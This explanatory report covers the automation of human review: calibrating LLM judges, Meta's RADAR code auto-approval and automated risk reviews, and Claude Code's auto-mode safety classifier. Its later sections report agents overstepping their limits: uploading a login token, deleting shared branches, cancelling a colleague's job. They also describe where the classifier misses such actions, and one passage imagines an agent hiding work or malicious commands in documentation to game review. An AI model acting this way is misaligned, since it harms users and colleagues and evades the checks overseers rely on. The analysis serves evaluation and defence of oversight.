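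Rare errors can be missing from the records. The documentation rule accounts for about 2,500 of the skipped reviews. Even if none of those changes contained a malicious instruction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.12%, or one in 830, by the 3/*n* rule from the start of this report. A busy project could make 830 documentation changes within months.

The rule can also change what people submit, and a replay of past decisions can't show this. Whoever wrote the documentation changes in the replay knew that reviewers would read them. Once people know that such changes go unread, a user guide becomes a good place to hide a command that installs malicious software. An AI agent rewarded for getting its work merged might also learn to put more of it in documentation files.

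When a team tests many rules on past decisions, one can by chance look more accurate than it is. Suppose the team tests 20 rules, each on a different 100 old cases, and each rule truly disagrees with reviewers 5% of the time. The chance that at least one rule shows no more than one disagreement is about 53%. If the team adopts that rule, it will expect an error rate of 1% or less and get 5%. The team can avoid this by using older cases to choose a rule and then testing that rule once on the most recent cases.

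And as with the manager who rejected everyone the recruitment tool scored "red", agreement means little if reviewers were only following the software.

### Disagreement is not the same as harm

The replay counts one disagreement with the translation rule whether an editor changed a comma or corrected a false date. Many disagreements about writing suggestions are probably matters of taste. But if a reviewer carelessly approved a dangerous change that the rule would also have approved, the replay counts that as agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore warn that the disagreement rate could overestimate or underestimate the harm.

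Taking severity into account could reverse the ranking of the two rules. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the editors' corrections fixed a serious error, while every documentation change that reviewers rejected contained one. The translation rule would then let through a serious error in about 0.6% of skipped reviews, and the documentation rule in about 1%.

A team can have someone grade the severity of a random sample of disagreements between the rule and the reviewer. The sample should also include some cases where the two agreed, because both may have made the same error.

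After a successful replay, it makes sense to run the rule in shadow mode, because it may do worse on live cases, as Google's moderation filter did. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their rules in a live system.

### Setting a threshold from human labels

The translation rule treated all short passages from low-risk subjects alike. Another approach is to have a model judge each case, accept its answer if it is confident enough, and send the rest to people. It is difficult to decide how confident the model must be. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets that threshold using recorded human labels. The model in the paper had to choose which of two texts most people would prefer, such as two summaries of the same post.

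**Estimating confidence.** The simplest ways to get a confidence score are to ask the model for one or to use the probability it assigns to its answer. Both gave scores that were far too high. On the summaries, the probabilities from GPT-4-turbo, a strong model at the time, differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 20 percentage points on average.

The researchers instead had the model imitate a panel of five people. They showed it five examples of one person's preferences and asked for its verdict, then did the same with four other people's examples. Confidence was high if the five verdicts agreed. This cut the average gap to about 4 points. Most of the improvement remained even when the researchers assigned the preferences in the examples at random, which left a gap of about 8 points. So the method seems to work largely because it varies how the question is asked,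 and only partly because it imitates real people.

**Testing thresholds on a calibration set.** The *calibration set* is a random sample of cases that people have already labelled, 500 in the summary experiment. The team starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the model disagreed with the majority of people in cases where its confidence was above that threshold. The team then calculates a plausible upper bound on the true disagreement rate, given the sample size. If the bound is below the target, the team tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops when the bound exceeds the target.

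In this invented example, the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence in each bound.

| Confidence threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | Fails |

The team would choose 0.90 and let the model decide 200 of the 500 cases, or 40%. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but that could easily be luck. Testing in a fixed order, from strict to loose, also prevents the team from trying many options and keeping the luckiest.

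Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way will meet the target with at least the chosen probability. With these settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the model will agree with the majority at least 90% of the time above the threshold.

They checked this by randomly splitting the summary data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times. The method met the 90% target in 90.8% of the runs. When they ignored the upper bound and used GPT-4-turbo with the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement was under 10%, they met the target in only 47.5%. Accepting everything for which the model's own confidence was above 0.9 met it in 42.0%.

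**The share of cases kept.** The models decided 55.7% of the summary comparisons, which would leave 44.3% for people. Two cheaper models judged first and passed along the cases they weren't confident about, so GPT-4-turbo made fewer than half of the automated decisions. With a target of 80% on conversations between users and chatbots, the models could decide 79.1% of cases. All three models are now obsolete, but a team can use the procedure with any model. A better model would probably let the team automate more cases for the same target.

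### When the guarantee fails

A guarantee of 90% agreement would be almost useless to the shop, because a judge that approved every draft would reach 95%. The target works for choosing between two summaries because neither answer is right nearly all the time. The shop should instead calibrate on bad drafts only and set a limit on the miss rate. To show with 90% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 10% of bad drafts, the shop would need to test it on at least 22 of them and find no misses. Finding 22 bad drafts would take about 440 randomly chosen drafts.

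The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the model decides. A judge could agree with people on 95% of kettle cases and 60% of baby monitor cases and still meet the target if enough of the cases were about kettles.

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. If the shop calibrates its judge in spring and starts selling furniture in summer, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method includes no check that would reveal this. The staff would have to label new cases and calibrate again. The auditing method of Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues offers some protection because it keeps adjusting the threshold, but it adjusts only after some errors have occurred.

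The guarantee also covers only agreement with the human labels, which may be wrong. This hardly matters for a refund, where the policy gives the answer, but on harder questions a second group of experts might choose differently from the first.

### Judgements on which experts disagree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into this problem in *TASTE*, when they tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. If AI is to take over some of that research, a person or a model has to choose which projects are worth doing, and there are no known correct answers to check those choices against.

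The team asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers reading each one. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team checked how reliable a preference was by comparing it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, hardly more than chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time on the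 92 remaining pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. Some models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

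Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The team replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred. Another commenter thought that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

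Models do better at some other kinds of research judgement. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests experiment design, the best model beat the human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. So a model's ability to plan a project well is not enough reason to let it choose the project.

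A laboratory that wanted to screen proposals with the method from *Trust or Escalate* would need labels to calibrate it. If it used all its researchers' judgements, other researchers would agree with the labels about half the time. If it used only the strongly confident judgements, the labels would be better, but only 65 of the 353 judgements that the team compared after discussion were strongly confident. The guarantee would then apply only to proposals that researchers judge with strong confidence, and the laboratory would have no reliable threshold for the other four fifths. Since the experts are unsure about these proposals, the laboratory would do better to have them talk for longer than to automate the choice.

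## Meta: automatic approval of code changes and product risk reviews

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried their rules only on old records. Meta uses similar rules on live code, and its software now merges many changes that no engineer has read. The company has also automated much of its product risk review, which assesses whether a new feature could invade users' privacy or harm children. Meta says it automates only the low-risk part in both cases. Outsiders can partly check this for code, because Meta counts the failures and has published some comparisons. For product risk, they have little evidence besides the company's statements.

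### How RADAR approves a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the company's system for automatically approving code changes. Meta built it because its engineers could no longer keep up with reviews. In one year the average change that a person merged doubled in size, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Together these increases mean about three times as much code per developer. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

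Suppose an AI agent deletes a function that nothing in Instagram uses any more. RADAR handles the change in five stages:

1. It identifies who or what wrote the change, because each kind of author has its own entry rules.
2. It applies fixed exclusions. A person always reviews open-source code, code that falls under American financial reporting law, and code for which Meta requires extra reviews.
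3. A machine-learning model, the *Diff Risk Score*, ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a *production incident*, a failure in a live service. Only changes in the safest part of the ranking go on.
4. A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a possible security hole, sends the change to a person.
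5. The change has to pass a last set of fixed checks. It then waits for a set time, in which a person can still reject it, before RADAR merges it.

The third stage is older than RADAR. Some teams used to freeze their code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week, and Meta first used the risk score to let safe changes through the freeze.

The entry rules differ a lot between authors.

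| Author of the change | What it needs to qualify | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same edit in many places | People approve the script once, and no AI reads its changes | None |
| A script that uses a language model | People approve its setup, and AI reads every change | Safest 20% |
| An AI agent following standing instructions | A good record over 60 days, and AI reads every change | Safest 50% if trusted, otherwise safest 20% |
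| An engineer | A suitable role and an on-call team, and AI reads every change | Safest 5% |

It makes sense that engineers face the strictest limit, because an engineer's next change may be nothing like the last one. An agent that does one narrow job thousands of times builds up a record for that job.

The confidence score in the fourth stage may be unreliable, since models are often overconfident. Adams and colleagues don't report how often their reviewer is right when its confidence score is 8. This matters less while the other stages work, but one part of Meta has relaxed the risk limit for automated authors so much that their changes effectively skip the third stage, so approval depends much more on the language model.

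### How an agent earns automatic approval

Meta's AI tool for routine code maintenance works from *runbooks*, each of which holds the instructions for one type of job, such as removing dead code. A runbook's changes can be approved automatically only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no production incidents and few of its changes were reverted (undone after merging) or rejected by human reviewers. The runbook must also have merged a minimum number of changes. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that runbook's edits. Meta can also ban a runbook permanently after an incident.

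This is a good use of old reviewer decisions, because each rejection counts against the runbook that produced the change. But a short clean record means little, and Adams and colleagues don't disclose the minimum number of changes required. A runbook that causes an incident once in every 500 changes has a 55% chance of making 300 changes without causing one. Meta lets its most trusted runbooks merge up to 2,000 changes a day, and at that rate the same runbook would cause about four incidents a day.

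By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 6,000 changes without an incident to show that a runbook running at the maximum rate would cause no more than one incident a day. At the time of the study, all the runbooks together were merging about 3,000 changes a week, or about 26,000 in 60 days, so at most four could have reached 6,000 changes in that period.

The daily limits probably protect Meta more than the 60-day record does. At the lowest limit, 10 changes a day, the runbook in the example would cause an incident about every 50 days, so Meta would have time to notice the problem and stop the runbook. Raising the limit in small steps lets Meta gather more evidence about a runbook before it can do more damage.

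A runbook's record also becomes less informative once its changes are approved automatically. Anyone can object during the waiting period, but review is no longer required. People stop reviewing the changes, so the rejection rate falls whether or not the changes are good. Having people review a random sample of changes would keep the rate meaningful, but Adams and colleagues don't describe doing this.

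RADAR treats engineers' own code more cautiously. If a change passes the first round of checks, its author can merge it immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter round, no person has to review it. The reviews done after merging could serve as an audit, since they would show how often people object to changes the software has passed, but the paper contains no figures on them.

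### What the failure rates show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day. The revert rate was one third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues give only these ratios, not the rates themselves.

Statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation, but RADAR picks the changes that were already least likely to fail. In the paper's illustration of the risk score, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Even if the other 40% were spread evenly over the remaining changes, the safer half of all changes would cause 22% of incidents and the riskier half 78%. The score could therefore produce a gap of more than three to one, as large as the gap in reverts, even if RADAR's other stages did nothing.

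The gap in incidents is much larger, but the exclusions and the 60-day record also favor safer changes, and deleting unused code rarely breaks anything. So the ratios can't show that RADAR reviews code as well as a person does. Meta could test this by sending engineers a random share of the changes RADAR was ready to approve and comparing the results.

Meta's calculation may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Meta divided the number of failures by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those may have gone live after a person approved them, but others may never have gone live and so could not fail. If every failure came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, and the comparison group contained only merged changes, the revert rate would be about half that of other changes instead of a third, and the incident rate would be about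 one thirtieth.

Even one thirtieth is a good result, because Meta only needs to know whether enough harm remains in these changes to justify an engineer's time, not whether the software is a better reviewer. Apparently little harm does remain. Experts also examined each incident, and an awkwardly worded footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This finding is more convincing because people usually overestimate how easy a mistake was to spot once they know about it, but the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided.

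Incident counts also don't measure severity, and one large outage can do more damage than hundreds of small ones. By June 2026, Meta insiders had told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that changes written by AI and reviewed only by AI had become very common, and that such code contributed to an embarrassing outage. Their account is about AI review at Meta in general, so it isn't evidence against RADAR in particular.

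### Moving the limit from 25% to 50%

Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and they conclude that safety did not get worse. But they don't give the approval, revert or incident rates under the 25% limit, so readers can't check that conclusion or tell how much automation increased.

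The published failure rates combine changes from before and after the move, which could hide a problem. Suppose the incident rate had been one seventieth of the ordinary rate, and the newly admitted changes were five times as risky as the old ones. If the new changes made up a tenth of the total, the combined rate would rise by 40%, to one fiftieth of the ordinary rate, which would still look excellent. Meta should have reported the changes between the 25% and 50% marks separately, because those were the ones it was deciding whether to admit.

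The "safest 50%" is also defined by rank rather than by a fixed level of risk. If AI agents made every code change twice as dangerous, half of the changes would still qualify, unless Meta compares new changes with a fixed set of old ones.

The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. The reduction is about 77% if the researchers meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% if they meant 3.3 times as long. They report a 35% reduction in the time spent waiting for and undergoing review. In any case, simple changes would probably have closed faster than complicated ones under human review too.

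### Where the reviewers' attention went at another company

Meta wants to free engineers to concentrate on risky changes, but Adams and colleagues don't report whether the engineers did so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, examines review at a different company, a mid-sized maker of business software. The company's chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

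Output per active developer doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of all pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
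| A human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra code got quick approvals or no human review.

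Signs of damage were slight. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell a little, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the number of pull requests tripled, so there were still far more reverts in total. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents, unnoticed defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so results may differ elsewhere.

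Results from public projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably caused it. Review was rarest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, whose rate fell below 30%.

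RADAR at least shows which changes nobody has read. When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the records show a human review even if the reviewer only glanced at the code. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and set targets for how thorough the remaining reviews should be.

Fewer reviews may also mean fewer engineers know how the code works, because people learn about a system by reading one another's changes. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis that found this loss acceptable so far, but they don't give its results.

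### Product risk review by questionnaire

Before Meta launches a feature, it is supposed to consider whether the feature could expose personal data, harm minors or spread falsehoods. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also legally requires Meta to do privacy reviews. Until 2025, people did almost all of the reviewing, and a product team could not launch a feature without their approval.

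In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but this would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide when to ask for it.

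The documents showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive subjects too, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with the company's European headquarters in Ireland.

Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest as friends people who have posted photos of the same event. The questionnaire asks whether the feature uses location data, and the team answers no, because it believes the software only compares pictures. But phones often store a photo's location in the image file, and the software has learned to use it. The feature starts suggesting a 14-year-old's account to strangers who were at the same swimming pool. Because of the team's honest mistake, the review never applies the rules on location and minors.

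Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts, because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". But he thought automation could streamline the reviews if Meta didn't push it too far. A former executive, who asked not to be named, expected Meta to prevent fewer harms if it launched products faster with less scrutiny.

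Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, because people can only do so much, though people should still check the AI's work. Her point has some force, since a tired reviewer with a long queue may also miss the swimming pool problem. Meta hasn't published how often its old manual reviews missed problems, so outsiders can't tell how well they worked.

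### "AI is not making risk decisions"

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write rules in advance and software applies them. For example, software could check a new product against a set of rules for deleting data before a person's final review. If the software flagged an issue, or the rules didn't cover the project, it would go to a person.

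Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so his disagreement with NPR was mainly about what to call them. The online shop's refund check also applies a rule that people wrote, and few would say it makes decisions about refund policy, but it does decide what happens to a particular draft. Similarly, if software lists a feature's requirements and no person looks before the launch, the software has in practice decided which risks count for that feature.

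The arrangement for uncovered issues can also fail, because it depends on the software detecting that something is missing from the rules. In the photo example, the form appears complete and every applicable rule has an answer, so the software would not call a person.

Critics in Britain took the matter to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to carry out "suitable and sufficient" risk assessments. In Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter with 24 signatories, charities and safety experts urged Ofcom to say publicly that assessments produced mainly by AI would not normally meet that standard. Figueiredo reported in *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (2025) that Meta repeated its denial. Ofcom said it was considering the letter, and that the staff who completed,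 reviewed and approved an assessment had to sign it. Signing makes those staff accountable but doesn't show that they examined the feature.

### From layoffs to "the fallback"

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of compliance and privacy for products, told staff in a memo that automated reviews had given more accurate and reliable results than manual ones, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. AI would review low-risk updates, and people would audit them later. People would still review products with high or new risks. The memo included the line "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

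Meta's fullest public account of its use of AI in risk review is Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, published in March 2026. It reports that the company carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems during product development. In most cases AI makes a first pass, which experts check for accuracy. Protti describes the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

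Some of this could improve on the old process. Software that scans the code might find the location data that the photo team left out of its answers. An early warning is also more useful than a review the week before launch, when changes are harder to make. But Protti gives no figures for outcomes to support his claim that they are "dramatically better". He also doesn't make clear how much the experts check. This would be real human review if they read every AI assessment before launch, but not if they only audited a few afterwards.

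In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 American states over features that the states said were addictive and harmful to young users. Meta denied the allegations. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* puts the expected cost at about $12.2 billion over ten years. The case concerned the kind of harm that product risk review is supposed to prevent, though it was not about automated reviews. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will check the new protections for teenagers.

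Meta's privacy programme also remains under an FTC order that came with a $5 billion penalty. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reports that the order requires certain positions and practices and binds the company until 2039. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta disputed the FTC's authority over the settlement, arguing that a federal court had exclusive jurisdiction.

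### Why "low-risk" means more for code

| | Code changes | Product features |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what judges the risk | Fixed exclusions, a risk score and an AI reviewer | Software that relies heavily on the product team's answers |
| What the author can choose | To ask for more human review | Whether to ask for human review, and how to answer the questions |
| Signs of failure | Incidents and reverts, which Meta logs | Complaints, leaks, investigations and lawsuits |
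| Usual remedy | Restore the old code | Change the feature, though the harm may be permanent |
| Published results | Failure rates relative to other changes | None |

An engineer whose change touches financial reporting can't declare it harmless, because RADAR classifies changes by where the code is located. Engineers can still influence the result, for example by splitting a risky change into several that look safe. A product team has far more influence over its risk review because it supplies the description being judged. It also gains from an early launch. Meta could reduce this influence if software read the feature's code and design documents, as Protti describes, and sent the project to a human reviewer whenever these conflicted with the team's answers. Someone outside the team should also decide which projects need a manual review.

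The harms differ just as much in how soon they appear and how easily they can be traced. When a code change crashes Instagram, Meta usually finds out within hours, and an engineer can often trace the crash to the change. If a feature makes some teenagers miserable, the effect may take years to show, and even then it is hard to separate from everything else in their lives. The August settlement included about $459 million for state claims over Cambridge Analytica, a scandal about misused Facebook data that became public in 2018.

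For the same reason, a 60-day record would be almost useless for judging most product risks. A feature could expose children to strangers for two months without anyone complaining to Meta. Past reviews of small, frequent updates, such as rewording a menu, might reasonably justify exempting similar ones, but no such reviews exist for a new way for adults to find teenagers' accounts, even if the team that built it has launched fifty harmless features.

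Code failures aren't always reversible either. Mitra (2026), in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, describes a configuration change in December 2024 that disrupted the routing of traffic across Meta's network. Engineers undid the change, but the routing was by then too inconsistent for this to restore service. They had to switch equipment in data centres off and on by hand, and the follow-up work took several days. RADAR's exclusions should therefore cover systems where a rollback might fail, however safe a particular change appears. Still, Meta did restore its network, which is not possible for a privacy failure that lets a stranger learn where a child goes swimming.

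Meta could produce much better evidence about product risk from the audits it says it already does. Suppose it carries out 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, or 27,000. Auditing a random 5% of those would take 1,350 full reviews a year, about 26 a week. If 1% of the automated decisions had missed a serious problem, the auditors would find 13 or 14 of these cases, enough to roughly estimate the total of 270. Meta could publish that estimate without revealing anything about an unreleased product.

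Drawing the sample before launch would be better, because an audit that finds a leak months later can't undo it. The auditors also need to examine the feature itself. They would have a good chance of finding the problem if they uploaded a few photos from a swimming pool and looked at whose accounts the feature suggests. If they only reread the photo team's questionnaire, they will see that the feature uses no location data and agree that the risk is low.

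## Coding agents: replacing permission prompts with an automated check

RADAR reviews code that an agent has already written. But an agent also runs commands while it works, and these can delete files or change a live database before there is any finished code to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally guarded against this by asking its user for permission. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a language model makes most of these decisions, and by December new versions of Claude Code started in it by default. Anthropic has published tests of both the automated check and the people it replaces.

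### Why Claude Code asked, and why users stopped reading

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, with access to the files, the network and the *shell*, the program that runs typed commands. At launch it could read files freely but needed the user's permission to change a file, run a command or go online. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could judge what a command would do.

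Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Better evidence of fatigue is that 62% of users had either switched the checks off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

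Two outside studies found similar habits. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt hadn't given enough information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

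Anthropic first tried a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which the agent could change project files without asking but had no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. But many tasks need the network or files outside the project, and users had to configure the sandbox for each of these tasks.

### From an incident log to blocking rules

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one incident an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster, and in another an agent tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such incidents to overeager agents that try to help but go further than the user intended.

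To test an automated check, the company collected 52 real overreaching actions that employees had refused at a prompt or that someone had flagged afterwards. The set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and record it.

The check also has more than twenty default rules that block the agent from destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or credentials it has no reason to trust, bypassing review, or interfering with other people's work. Two incidents from the log illustrate these rules.

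| The user's request | What the agent did | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) | Found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them | Block irreversible destruction. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer |
| "Cancel my job" | Looked for a job with a similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete the closest match | Block changes to jobs the agent didn't create. The job could have been a colleague's |

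The check has to compare each action with what the user asked for. Banning these commands outright wouldn't work, because users often want to delete branches and cancel jobs. Under the check's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

Anthropic has kept revising the rules. Its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists dozens of later additions, such as a ban on merging a pull request that no person has approved. Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. Auto mode used to block every direct upload to a project's main branch, but it now allows them unless the content breaks another rule.

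### Three tiers and a way back to a person

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Always allowed.** The agent can read and search files. It can also do specific things that the user has approved in advance, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code.
2. **Allowed because the user can reverse them.** The agent can edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps the earlier copies.
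3. **Sent to a classifier.** A language model applies the blocking rules to everything else, including most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project.

Many users had approved whole families of commands to avoid prompts. Auto mode ignores any approval broad enough to let the agent run any command, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again and reasons at length before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In trials, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. When Anthropic removed the user's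 messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This stops an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, and helps a user whose legitimate work keeps triggering a rule. In automated runs there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's March design ended such a run, but according to the later documentation, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent continues.

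### What the first tests showed

| | Fast decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% (850) | 0.4% (40) |
| Misses on the 52 overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% (about 9) |

The second look removes about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions, but it lets through roughly one more of every ten dangerous actions. That is probably a good trade if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones, and the second look would let through about one more of them.

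The false-alarm rate is fairly precise because it comes from 10,000 actions. The miss rate is less precise because it comes from only 52 overreaching actions, nine of which the classifier missed. If the true miss rate were 30%, a test of this size would show nine or fewer misses about 3% of the time. If it were 9%, the test would show nine or more about 4% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

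The 17% may also be too low. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the fast decision and to compare options for what the classifier should read, so the actions served partly as development examples, like those used for an LLM judge. The set also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, and employees who approved prompts without reading them would have missed some.

The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, a lower rate than it had on real incidents.

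### Mistaking one permission for another

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it.

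The classifier could also treat the approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent. As with Meta's runbooks, a short record without failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten approvals in a row without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 25.9%.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users can help by setting limits such as "don't push", which auto mode treats as a reason to block uploads. But Claude Code can lose these limits when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

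*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests soon after auto mode launched. Each of the 128 tasks had a clear aim but left open exactly what the agent should change, how far it should go or how risky the work was. Auto mode let through 81% of the resulting dangerous actions. Over a third of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so it was almost no help in telling them apart on these tasks.

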